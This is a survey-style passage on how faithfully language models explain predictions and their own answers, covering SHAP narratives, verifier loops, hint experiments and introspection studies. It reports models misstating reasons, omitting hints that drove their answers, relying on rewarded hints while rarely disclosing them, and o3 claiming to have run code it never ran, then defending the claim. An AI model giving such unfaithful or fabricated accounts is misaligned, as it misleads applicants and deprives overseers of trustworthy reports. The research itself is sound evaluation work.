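In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) added a second language model, the extractor, to turn the narrative into entries that a program can compare with a table of numbers. The extractor reads the narrative without seeing the tool's output and fills in a value, a sign and a rank for each input the narrative mentions. The value is the applicant's own figure, such as a loan term of 48 months, and the extractor leaves it blank if the narrative gives no figure. The sign is +1 if the narrative presents the input as pushing the prediction up and −1 if it presents it as pushing the prediction down. The rank is the input's place in the order of importance that the narrative implies. A simple rule then compares each entry with the applicant's record and the SHAP values.

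One formula gives value accuracy, sign accuracy and rank accuracy:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{j:\,x_j \neq \varnothing} \delta(x_j, x_j^*)}{n - n_\varnothing}$$

Here *x*<sub>j</sub> is what the narrative states about input *j*, and *x*<sub>j</sub>* is the correct entry. The function δ equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. The narrative mentions *n* inputs, and *n*<sub>∅</sub> is the number of blank entries, which count as neither matches nor mismatches.

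*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) includes a narrative with errors on all three measures. A language model had to explain a prediction about whether a student would pass, using the four inputs with the largest SHAP values. It gave the value for how often the student goes out as 5 instead of 4. It described weekend drinking as a positive influence, although its SHAP value was negative. It also swapped the importance ranks of going out and past class failures. If the narrative gives a figure for every input, it scores as follows.

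| Measure | Correct entries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Sign | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Rank | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |

Swapping two inputs puts both at the wrong rank, so rank accuracy tends to look worse than the narrative reads. Value accuracy depends on how the formula treats blanks. If the narrative gave figures for only two inputs, and the figure for going out was wrong, its value accuracy would drop to 0.50 with blanks left out. He and Martens use a version of the formula that counts a blank as correct, which would keep the score at 0.75 and give a narrative with no figures a perfect 1.

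The method also depends on the extractor reading the narratives correctly. To test this, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled the SHAP values among the inputs, had GPT-4o write 60 narratives from the scrambled tables, and compared the narratives with the original tables. The check flagged all 60. The researchers also wrote 60 narratives themselves, and the check flagged eight. One was a false alarm, and the other seven contained real mistakes or vague wording. The researchers' narratives scored about 97 percent on sign, no better than those of the language models they were testing.

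### Five models explain 400 adverse decisions

In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck and colleagues applied this method in autumn 2026 to people who had received adverse decisions. They trained a predictive model on each of four datasets, covering German loan applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese school students and American law students. Each prediction led to a decision, and they sampled 100 people with an adverse decision from each dataset. Only the credit decision resembles the original purpose of the data. The others were hypothetical, such as denying a promotion to an employee who the model predicted would leave.

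Five language models then wrote to each person, in at most 250 words. The prompt contained the person's details, typical figures for people who had been accepted, the three inputs with the largest SHAP values, and a note that a positive value pushes towards the adverse outcome. The extractor was Grok 4.20, from a company that made none of the five models, because language models tend to favour text from their own family. These results are for prompts that included protected attributes such as age and sex, which the predictive models never used.

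| Language model | Value accuracy (%) | Sign accuracy (%) | Rank accuracy (%) | Sign accuracy, German loans only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 | 98.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 | 92.7 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 | 81.0 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 | 60.5 |

The models rarely miscopied a figure, but the smaller ones had much more trouble stating the direction of an effect. GPT-4o mini got the sign right for 71.2 percent of inputs. With three inputs per narrative, that is an average of nearly one reversed reason per narrative, compared with about one in every 24 narratives for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the German loans, GPT-4o mini got 60.5 percent of the signs right, where random guessing would get half.

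None of the five models was the best available at the time. Van den Bulck and colleagues used a newer one, Claude Opus 5.5, to check the text of their paper. Since the two most expensive models did best here, the stronger models released since would probably make fewer of these errors. Small models still matter, because a bank that doesn't want to send its applicants' details to an outside company may run one on its own computers. Cost is a weaker reason to choose a small model, since a 250-word letter from Claude Sonnet 4.6 probably costs less than a cent at the prices Van den Bulck and colleagues list.

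### Why the signs come out reversed

In 86 percent of the sign errors, the language model presented a favourable input as a reason for the adverse decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these statements plausible falsehoods. The smaller models misreported more than half of the favourable inputs this way, compared with 3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Many of these errors came from inputs that sound bad but helped the applicant. In the German data, having no checking account, having no known savings and having a "critical" credit history all counted in the applicant's favour. These three entries accounted for 43 percent of the sign errors on that dataset. GPT-4o mini never described them correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80 to 94 percent of the time.

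Here the language model's learned associations about the world overrode the number in the prompt. In the clearest example, from the Saudi data, one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini got the direction wrong in 37 of 39 such cases. Its justification was that more experience "correlates with stability and commitment". The predictive model had not learned that pattern, though it may well hold for employees in general.

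The error affected women and younger employees more often. More than half of the women had one to five years of experience, compared with about a quarter of the men, and the gap between employees aged 21 to 30 and older ones was even wider. As a result, GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important input right for 70 percent of men but only 37 percent of women, and for 67 percent of older employees but only 34 percent of younger ones.

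To test whether GPT-4o mini was reacting to age itself, Van den Bulck and colleagues relabelled the young employees as older and changed nothing else. Accuracy stayed about the same, at 32 percent. The model would have made the same mistake about anybody with a short career. Hiding age and sex from it therefore doesn't solve the problem, and a woman denied a promotion would still be more likely than a man to get a false reason.

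Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had already deliberately provoked this behaviour by giving four language models SHAP tables with the signs and the order of importance reversed. If the models had copied these tables with their normal error rates, about 4 percent of the signs would have matched the originals by accident. Instead, 15 to 31 percent matched, depending on the model. The models had apparently corrected claims that made no sense, such as that scoring goals lowers a football team's chance of winning the man-of-the-match award. On the student data, they most often corrected the claim that past failures help a student pass.

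When an explaining agent changes a surprising output to match common knowledge, it hides the odd behaviour that an auditor most needs to see. For example, if a badly built credit model marked applicants down for having savings, the language model might say that savings helped them, because savings usually count in an applicant's favour.

Language models also misreport the data they are given in tasks other than explanation. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) describes tests in which models had to turn supplied facts into sentences. Small and medium-sized models hallucinated about twice as often when the facts were counterfactual as when they were true, while large models were about equally reliable with both. In one case, the data dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout wrote the historically correct 1620, despite instructions to preserve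 every value exactly.

One way to test whether a narrative follows its evidence is to change the evidence completely. *DISSOLVR* (2026), which presents a system for predicting how well chemicals dissolve, compares 30 narratives about the trained predictor with 30 about a version with random settings. The two sets agreed very little, so the language model wasn't just repeating textbook chemistry. However, the test only shows that the text responds to the numbers, so a language model that reversed every sign would also pass.

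Prior expectations explain only some of the reversed signs. Sometimes the language model had to justify an adverse decision when nothing in the prompt supported it. For a third of the students, all three inputs in the prompt pointed towards passing. The cut-off for compulsory remedial classes was only a 10 percent risk of failing, so a student could be doing better than average and still have to attend. An accurate letter would have explained that the main inputs all helped and the cut-off was strict. The two Mistral models instead presented favourable inputs as risks, telling students who had never failed a class that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

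GPT-4o mini also changed the facts for some Saudi employees. It replaced an employee's entry with the one most common among accepted employees, then wrote a criticism based on the false entry. People who had outside job offers read that they had few, and that this "might suggest a lack of confidence in your current role". An employee would notice that mistake because she knows about her own job offers, but that knowledge wouldn't help her notice a reversed sign.

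### A small model explains a 94 percent risk

The credit audit in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (August 2026) follows a single narrative from the tool's output to the finished text. Pratama and Tseng built the kind of system that much of the literature recommends. It gave a small language model, phi-2, only facts calculated by other programs, including the four strongest inputs for the applicant and whether each increased or decreased the risk. The settings made phi-2 return the same text for the same prompt.

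The applicant is a 34-year-old renter who earns $92,000 a year and wants to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The predictive model put the risk of default at 94 percent. In the attributions, the loan amount unsurprisingly had the largest effect, roughly three times that of the next input.

| Input | Attribution | What phi-2 wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Raised the risk (+0.330) | Nothing |
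| Renting | Raised the risk | Raised the risk |
| Venture as the purpose | Lowered the risk (−0.072) | Raised the risk |
| Income | Lowered the risk (−0.057) | Raised the risk |
| Age | Lowered the risk (−0.009) | Raised the risk |

Phi-2 gave the wrong direction for three of the four inputs it named, and it left out the one that mattered most. An applicant who believed this narrative might look for a different purpose for the loan or wait until she was older, although she should have asked for less money instead. The text reads well and puts her in the right risk band, so a loan officer could easily miss the errors.

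Pratama and Tseng partly blame the attributions. The system averaged the scores from SHAP and LIME, on the theory that their agreement would cancel out each method's quirks. The two methods agreed on eight of the ten most important inputs across applicants, but not on their order. The rank correlation was 0.43, which could easily be due to chance with so few inputs. LIME's top input, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. Averaging two such rankings produces a third that neither method supports, so even a narrative that reported the averaged scores perfectly would have given a rather arbitrary account of which inputs mattered most.

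The signs also varied a lot between applicants. Across the 100 explained predictions, income raised the risk in about half and lowered it in the others. The most common sign for loan amount held in only 59 percent. Pratama and Tseng describe the direction for income as close to a coin flip, which is true across applicants but doesn't mean the direction is random for this applicant. As they acknowledge, a model can reasonably treat the same income differently depending on the size of the loan.

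Unstable signs are therefore not a very convincing explanation of what phi-2 did, because the prompt stated the direction of the strongest inputs for this applicant, however much it varied for others. The paper's other explanation fits better, that phi-2, a small model, fell back on associations it had learned between ventures and speculation and between young borrowers and risk. The prompt may have made this easier because it also listed, without directions, the inputs that matter most across all applicants and those to which the predictions are most sensitive. Income was on both lists. Age wasn't among the four inputs with directions, so phi-2 made up a direction for it.

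Pratama and Tseng warn that one audited failure "cannot establish a rate", but it does disprove their earlier draft's claim that the narratives accurately reflected the attributions. The case also shows the limits of careful prompting, since the system had no step for checking the text phi-2 wrote.

### Checking the finished narrative

Pratama and Tseng propose three checks on the text. The membership check requires every input in the narrative to be among the reasons given in the prompt. The direction check compares the stated direction of each input with its attribution, as sign accuracy does. The coverage check requires the narrative to name the strongest input. The phi-2 narrative fails all three because it adds age, reverses the directions of income and the venture, and omits the loan amount.

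The membership check catches errors that sign accuracy can't, because an input that isn't in the tool's output has no sign to compare. GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 28 percent of its letters to students in poor health and 2 percent of its letters to students in good health. In nearly half of these mentions, it wrote that health had affected the outcome, although the prompt included a statement that the predictive model didn't use health.

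If a narrative fails, Pratama and Tseng recommend sending a fixed template instead. For their applicant, it might read: "The loan amount raised your estimated risk the most. Renting also raised it. The purpose of the loan lowered it." This is less like a story, but she would still learn about the loan amount. Templates can also claim too much, as with the man who had to be "at least" 66.3 years old, but a designer can find and fix that sentence once for everybody.

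Pratama and Tseng say the checks need no further calls to a language model, which is optimistic for free prose. A program can easily find the word "income" in a sentence, but it is harder to work out whether the sentence means that income raised or lowered the risk. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used an extractor for this task. The task becomes trivial only if the narrator must also submit its claims in a fixed format, and then someone must check that the claims match the text.

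A stricter test checks the arithmetic. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) describes an audit in which the baseline, the contributions cited in the narrative and a remainder must add up to the stated estimate. Every number in the prose must also appear in the tool's output. The designers use this audit to screen training examples and to evaluate the finished model. In the loan example, a correct narrative gives 0.20 + 0.275 − 0.075 = 0.40. If the language model changed income's contribution to +0.075, the sum would be 0.55, and the program would reject the text on the arithmetic alone. The audit works only if the narrative states the numbers, but many designers tell their language models to leave out SHAP values because lay readers find them confusing. The remainder must also come from the tool, because a language model that could choose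 it freely could make any sum match the estimate.

Another approach is to have a different language model judge the explanation. Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, used three open models of modest size to both write and verify explanations. The researchers read the explanations themselves and found that 22 to 41 percent were wrong, depending on the model that wrote them. These figures include omissions and unsupported causal claims, so they aren't comparable with sign accuracy.

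The quality of the verifier made a big difference. These are the results for the 940 explanations by the best writer, gpt-oss 20B, of which 209 were faulty.

| Verifier | Faulty explanations rejected | Faulty explanations accepted | Sound explanations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 182 | 27 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 9 | 200 | 23 |

With Qwen3 as the verifier, 740 explanations would have reached users, and fewer than 4 percent of them would have been faulty. (This assumes 182 rejections. The paper's text gives 164, which would make the share somewhat higher.) DeepSeek-R1 approved nearly everything and rejected more sound explanations than faulty ones, so using it would provide almost no verification. Qwen3 was the worst of the three models at writing explanations but the best at verifying them, so a designer can't choose a verifier by how well it writes.

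### Sending the narrative back for revision

Rejecting a narrative leaves the applicant with a template or nothing; He and Martens instead had the language model rewrite it. They worked with 100 predictions from five datasets and explained each using the four inputs that influenced it most. DeepSeek-V3 wrote four sets of starting narratives, and they kept the worst set to leave more room for improvement.

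In the simplest version, the loop works like this:

1. A language model acting as the evaluator extracts the value, sign and rank of each input from the narrative.
2. An ordinary program compares the entries with the SHAP table and reports, for example, that the feature "savings" contains an error in its value.
3. A language model acting as the narrator receives this report along with its original instructions, including the SHAP table, and rewrites the text.
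4. The evaluator reads the new version. The loop ends when it finds no errors or the narrator has used up its rewrites.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles and no critic, the number of unfaithful narratives fell from 30 to 6 after one rewrite and to 3 after two. A critic is an extra component that gives the narrator instructions for fixing each error. When He and Martens added one, 9 narratives were still unfaithful, or 8 when the instructions came from fixed rules.

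More guidance made things worse partly because the guidance was too literal. In one narrative, the four inputs appeared in the right order, but the last began with "most critically", which made that input sound more important than it was. The critic told the narrator to reorder the sentences and change nothing else, but they were already in order, so the narrator changed nothing in round after round. Weaker narrators did need the guidance, however. DeepSeek-V3.2 left 14 narratives unfaithful when it worked without a critic and five when it had one. He and Martens attribute ten of the 14 to feedback that named an error without explaining how to fix it.

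He and Martens also tried adding an agent to improve the flow of the text. It suggested useful changes, such as splitting long sentences, but it also proposed grouping all the positive factors together, which scrambled their order of importance, and sometimes reversing an effect to fit common sense. With this agent included, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with 25 to 28 unfaithful narratives, barely fewer than the 30 it started with. The agent's suggestions for plausibility conflicted directly with faithfulness and undid most of the other agents' work.

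The evaluator made many of the remaining errors. When a narrative calls one effect "slight" and the next "minor", even a person might not know which is meant to be larger. To reduce such misreadings, He and Martens had five different language models read each narrative and took a majority vote on every entry. With voting and the simplest version of the loop, one in 100 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's narratives remained unfaithful.

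Voting helps only if most of the models can read the text correctly. He and Martens examined 18 narratives that the vote got wrong. In ten of them, two of the five models were right but were outvoted, and in four no model was right. DeepSeek-V3.2 read 13 of the 18 correctly, so systems built on it often did better without the other models' votes.

### What the checks can't catch

The drop from 30 to 3 may overstate the improvement, because the same evaluator guides the rewriting and scores the results. If it consistently accepts an incorrect phrase, the narrator gets no feedback on it and the final count omits it. He and Martens read the narratives that the evaluator still flagged, but considered it impractical to read the much larger number that it passed. They relied instead on the earlier test in which GPT-4o had flagged all 60 faulty narratives.

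That test was easy because shuffling the SHAP values usually puts several errors into a narrative, and the extractor had to notice only one for the narrative to count as caught. A single reversed sign among four correct ones is harder to catch, and the test doesn't show how often an extractor would miss it. The result also comes from GPT-4o, while He and Martens used five other models. A better experiment would have people read a random sample of the narratives that passed, or at least give them to an extractor that had played no part in the loop. The vote has the same problem, since the voters changed the scoring as well as the feedback, and it's unclear how much of the fall from three unfaithful narratives to one comes from better text.

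Mermigkis and colleagues have the same problem with their revision step. They sent 65 faulty explanations back for rewriting, and the verifier eventually approved nearly all of them, most within a few attempts. But the verifier accepts some faulty text, and allowing up to ten attempts gives a faulty rewrite more chances to pass. They had read the original explanations for accuracy but don't report doing the same for the approved rewrites.

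The changes to the narratives are somewhat reassuring. In one of He and Martens's examples, the original text said only that an input "slightly" improved the odds, while the revised text called it "the second most impactful factor". The narrator's revision made the text easier for the evaluator to read, and in this case for people too.

Extraction errors also limit how small an error rate anyone can measure. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 of their extractor's forms by hand and found 94 entirely correct. One of the six mistakes concerned a sign. One extraction error in about 300 signs hardly affects the result for GPT-4o mini, which got 29 percent of signs wrong, but it is a noticeable fraction of the 1.4 percent measured for Claude Sonnet 4.6. As narrators improve, a growing share of the reported errors will come from the checker. After ten rounds of revision in He and Martens's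 experiments, 27 narratives from five models were still flagged, and 23 of those flags were the evaluator's mistakes.

Narratives also contain statements that these measures don't score. Van den Bulck and colleagues print a letter by Claude Sonnet 4.6 to an applicant for a 48-month German loan. The letter scores 100 percent on value, sign and rank. It correctly reports that a "critical" credit history helped, which the smaller models tended to get wrong. It then advises the applicant that the most effective step would be to ask for a much shorter loan, ideally around 18 months, and suggests borrowing less. The prompt had asked for advice, but nobody had run the credit model on a shorter or smaller loan. By the definition used here, the advice is a hallucination unless another tool call supports it, and it's also the part of the letter the applicant is most likely to act on.

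The reasons that narrators add are equally hard to check. The same letter explains that a low balance "signals limited financial cushion", which is sensible but isn't in the SHAP values. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to detect bad reasons by using another language model to score how improbable their wording was. This worked on isolated sentences that they had altered by hand, where the score rose in 42 of 47 cases. It failed on the narratives written from reversed tables, where the score fell for the reasons given by two of the four models. The narrators had probably written natural-sounding justifications for the false claims.

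Finally, all these methods treat the tool's output as the truth, so even a perfect checker could approve "your income raised your risk" for the credit model that never reads income. The size of this problem varies by application, but it can be large. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP's scores for 116 features inside a language model with the measured effects of changing each feature directly. With a linear classifier, SHAP's scores had a weak but real correlation with the effects for importance (0.26), but the correlation for direction (−0.05) was not statistically different from zero. The classifier's own weights reached 0.41 for direction, so the features did have directions that a method could detect. Features inside a language model are very different from the fields on a loan application, and the result may not carry over.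 But in a setting like the one tested, a narrator with 100 percent sign accuracy would report directions with no detectable relation to cause and effect.

Correct attributions can also mislead. In Pratama and Tseng's data, lenders assign each loan a grade that already reflects the applicant's history of defaults. The predictive model relies heavily on the grade, so a past default ranks sixteenth of seventeen inputs. A narrative that lists the four strongest inputs will almost never mention it. An applicant whose old default led to a poor grade would read that the grade raised her risk, but not why the grade was poor. The narrative would still pass the membership, direction and coverage checks.

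## When a model explains its own answers and actions

A program can catch a misreported SHAP value because the number exists before the language model writes about it. When a language model makes the lending decision itself and the applicant asks why it refused her, it generates a self-explanation like any other text, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its input includes the application, the bank's instructions, its decision and her question. The input may also include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it wrote before deciding, although some systems delete that before the next message.

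As it writes, the model can use not only those words but also the activations it computed while processing the earlier text, which may contain some information about how it reached the decision. But it doesn't have to use them. A stranger who read the same conversation could also write a sensible paragraph about why a lender might refuse her, and she couldn't tell that paragraph from one based on the model's actual computation.

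### How a model adds 36 and 59

In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. They used a method that breaks the model's activations into interpretable parts, called features, and traces how these affect one another. They found two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was somewhere near 92. The other used only the last digits, and a feature for "6 plus 9" led to a number ending in 5. Together, the two results gave 95.

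When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is how schools teach addition, and it gives the right result, so a reader has no reason to doubt it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without their guidance. If that's right, the two skills developed separately, and the model's explanations needn't match its calculations.

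The tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so it can't strictly rule out that the model also carries a 1 somewhere. But the parts the researchers found do affect its output. In a related task, the model had to complete the year in a journal citation. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

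The same model's accounts are sometimes faithful and sometimes not, but they all read like ordinary worked solutions. When it had to find the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it was taking the square root of 64, and the traces showed that step. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily do, it wrote that it had run a calculation, but the traces showed no sign of one. When the user suggested an answer to such a problem, it worked backwards from that answer and wrote steps that would lead to it.

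### Planting a hint and looking for it in the reasons

Tracing a single short prompt takes a few hours of human effort, so most of the evidence about self-explanations comes from a quicker experiment that doesn't look inside the model. The experimenter asks a question, then asks it again with a hint towards a particular answer, and keeps the cases where the model switches to that answer. The hint apparently caused the switch, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

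*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the hint-based test design to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that models followed cues, such as an answer attributed to an expert, without mentioning them in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so the detail in an explanation isn't a sign that it's accurate.

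Young tested 12 models whose weights are public on 498 multiple-choice questions, using the same six types of hint, and the hints always pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, another told the model that it had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation, and another said the answer came from unauthorized access to the answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs. A language model judged that the reasoning relied on the hint in 69.7 percent of these runs. Young also ran a cruder check that searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words such as "professor". These are the results for five of the models.

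| Model | Reasoning judged to acknowledge the hint (%) | Hint words in the reasoning (%) | Hint words in the final answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.8 | 5.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 93.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 95.5 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 99.3 | 79.9 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 59.5 | 29.8 |

DeepSeek-R1's rate is almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young thinks the likely reasons are more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. The rate also depends on how the runs are judged. A second method of classifying the same runs put the overall rate at 82.6 percent instead of 69.7. No single percentage therefore describes how faithful a model's reasoning is. The differences between types of hint are more informative. Models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79 percent of the time, the professor's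 opinion 54 percent and their own supposed earlier answer only 36 percent. A lending model might follow a branch manager's remark about an applicant without ever mentioning it.

The last two columns matter to the applicant because she will usually see the final answer but not the reasoning. Across all 12 models, words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning and 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young interprets this difference as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that the models were answering multiple-choice questions and nobody had asked them for reasons. The experiment shows that a user who reads only the answer will usually miss the hint, but it doesn't show how the model would have replied if asked directly why it gave that answer.

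*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests disclosure more directly. The experimenters inserted a sentence into a model's reasoning that told it to leave out something the answer would normally include, such as Einstein, and gave a justification. Some justifications were mild, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name, and others were extreme, such as a declared hatred of humans. The insertions changed what the models wrote, but the models did not disclose them. The test is somewhat artificial because the inserted sentence didn't come from the model. But the sentence was in the text before the answer, so the model didn't need insight into its own activations to find it.

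How often a model discloses a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6 percent of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. Chen and colleagues trained a model in settings where using a hint earned it reward, and it came to rely on the hint but mentioned it in under 2 percent of cases.

A model that leaves a hint out of its explanation isn't necessarily concealing it. *Thought Branches* (2025) distinguishes several ways a hint could affect the reasoning. It might produce one badly illogical step that the model would otherwise have rejected, or it might bias many steps slightly, with the effect building up mostly unmentioned. The paper proposes to tell these apart by restarting the reasoning from different sentences and seeing how the final answers shift. If the influence is spread over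 forty sentences, there may be no single moment when the model used the hint and could have recorded doing so. The resulting explanation still misleads the applicant, but instructing the model to be honest might not fix it.

### Hints that arrive through a tool

A lending agent would get most of its information from documents it retrieves, but the experiments above put the hint in the user's message. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared the two placements in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 public models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of the user's leanings. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history. They put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a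 tool call.

They counted how often the answer took the user's side, and how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor it. Suppose 55 of 100 answers take the user's side and the reasoning behind 33 of them states that decision. The rate of stated tailoring is then 33 out of 55, or 0.60. The rate of unstated adoption is

$$0.55 \times (1 - 0.60) = 0.22$$

so 22 of the 100 answers match the user's preference without an explanation in the reasoning.

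All 15 models stated the tailoring less often when the evidence came from a tool, with the rate falling by 0.08 to 0.77 depending on the model. The rate at which they adopted the preference without stating it was 0.03 to 0.21 higher for evidence from tools. All 15 also stated the tailoring less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material.

These figures may overstate how much went unreported. Each scenario appears twice, with the evidence about the user pointing to a different side each time. A model that ignored the evidence and always took the same side would match the user in half of the cases, and its reasoning would correctly mention no tailoring. The measured match rates were close to half, at 0.43 to 0.58. Gema and colleagues reduce the problem by excluding cases where the model took a firm position without any evidence about the user, but some accidental matches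 probably remain. If models are less influenced by tool results, accidental matches would make up a larger share of the tool cases and account for part of the gap.

The researchers also instructed the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and state how it had shaped the answer. The gap in unstated adoption between tools and user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because unstated adoption rose when the evidence was in the user's message. Telling an agent to cite its influences therefore doesn't guarantee that it will, and looking only at the gap can make worse explanations seem like an improvement.

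### Comparing a model's claims with its own SHAP values

In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) calculated SHAP values for four small language models that predicted bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring professional licences. Explaining one loan application took about 440 runs of the model. A bank could run the model that many times for a disputed case, but an applicant outside the bank could not.

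The researchers also asked each model whether a given input would have a positive, neutral or negative impact on the prediction. They compared the reply with the correlation between the input's values and its SHAP values across 250 records, and treated correlations between −0.1 and 0.1 as neutral. Random replies would agree 33 percent of the time. When the models also had to give a short reason, agreement averaged 57 percent for Gemma 2, 47 percent for Llama 3.2, 37 percent for Mistral and 29 percent for Qwen 2.5. On the loans, Gemma 2 described 8 of 12 inputs correctly and Qwen 2.5 described 3. The models made mistakes even about the inputs that influenced them most.

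AlMarri and colleagues conclude that the models relied on the names of the inputs, so that a word like "profit" suggested an effect regardless of how the model used the number. GPT-4o mini reversed signs for a similar reason, but it had the correct numbers in its prompt, while these models had only the input names.

The comparison is weaker evidence about individual explanations. The models had to describe an input's effect in general, without seeing an application, but the effect of income can differ between applicants. The question was also easy to misread, because "positive" in the bankruptcy task meant more likely to go bankrupt, and a model might have called profit positive because profit is good for a company. Some of the models also predicted barely better than chance, so they had little consistent behaviour to describe. Repeating the test with a current model, one real decision at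 a time, would be more informative.

### Actions that never happened

A model's account of what it did is easier to check than its account of why, but it can also be false. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often described actions it had not taken. In one conversation, a user asked for a large prime number. The model had no tool for running code, but it said it had generated the number with a Python program and tested it. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a copying error and still claimed to have used the program.

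This is worse for the listener than a vague reason, because a claim to have run a test sounds like evidence. The model answered the follow-up question with a second false statement in support of the first, although the chance to ask follow-up questions should be an advantage of conversation. Transluce suggested that deleted reasoning might contribute, because when a user asks what the model did, it must reconstruct the answer without its earlier chain of thought.

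Developers now test for some of these fabrications. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test for "input hallucinations", such as claiming to have tools that nobody provided or inventing the content of missing files. *Section 4a* of the same notes reports that the model makes far fewer misleading claims about its own actions. Training therefore seems to reduce the problem, and the 2025 rate for o3 is probably a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. But a lower rate of false claims doesn't help a listener recognise those that remain.

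### Can a model report on its own internal states?

The addition example and the hint experiments might suggest that a model has no more insight into itself than the stranger reading the transcript. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this view. It calls self-explanations "questionably faithful" for three reasons: models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs, asking a model to explain a decision can change it, and models tend to flatter users and to justify even wrong answers coherently.

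The second reason means that the bank may alter the decision if it asks for the reasons at the same time, but gets a reconstruction if it asks afterwards. The third reason explains why an explanation might be false, but doesn't show that any particular one is. So the dispute is mostly about the first reason, the claim that models have no access to their own processing, which experiments can test.

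In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model can detect a concept inserted into its own activations. He recorded the pattern of activations that a concept produces, added that pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Someone reading only the transcript would have had to guess, because it contained no clue. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time, and it almost never reported an injected thought when there wasn't one.

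A second experiment is closer to explaining a decision. Lindsey put an out-of-place word into the model's reply, such as "bread" after a sentence about a painting, and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called it an accident. But when he also added the "bread" pattern to the model's earlier activations, it tended to accept the word as intended and invent a reason for it. The model apparently had some access to its earlier internal state and was checking the word against it.

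In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from the same kind of data. The first model predicted itself better, which suggests that it used information the second model didn't have. This advantage held for simple tasks but disappeared for more complex ones.

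Anthropic's tracing work shows where such information could come from. Claude declines to answer questions about people by default, but a feature that signals a familiar name turns this default off. When the researchers activated the feature artificially, Claude stated that Michael Batkin, whose name was unfamiliar to it, plays chess. Claude's "I don't know" therefore depends on an internal signal about its own knowledge. The signal also misfires without any interference, when a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person. Newer models still have related problems. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had, in "a surprising number of cases", confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

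These results contradict the claim that models have no access to their internal states, but they don't show that a model's reasons for refusing a loan are accurate. Noticing a strong, artificial signal one time in five is much easier than working out which of twenty inputs determined a decision. Lindsey also knew which concept he had injected, so he could check the model's answers, while a loan applicant has no known answer to compare with the model's reasons.

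Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that most existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations. Many tests remove or change words in the input and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. But the same model can give different answers to the same input, and trivial edits such as removing a comma can change the prediction. A model may also answer from what it learned in training instead of from the input, so it can keep labeling a review positive after the tester has removed every positive word.

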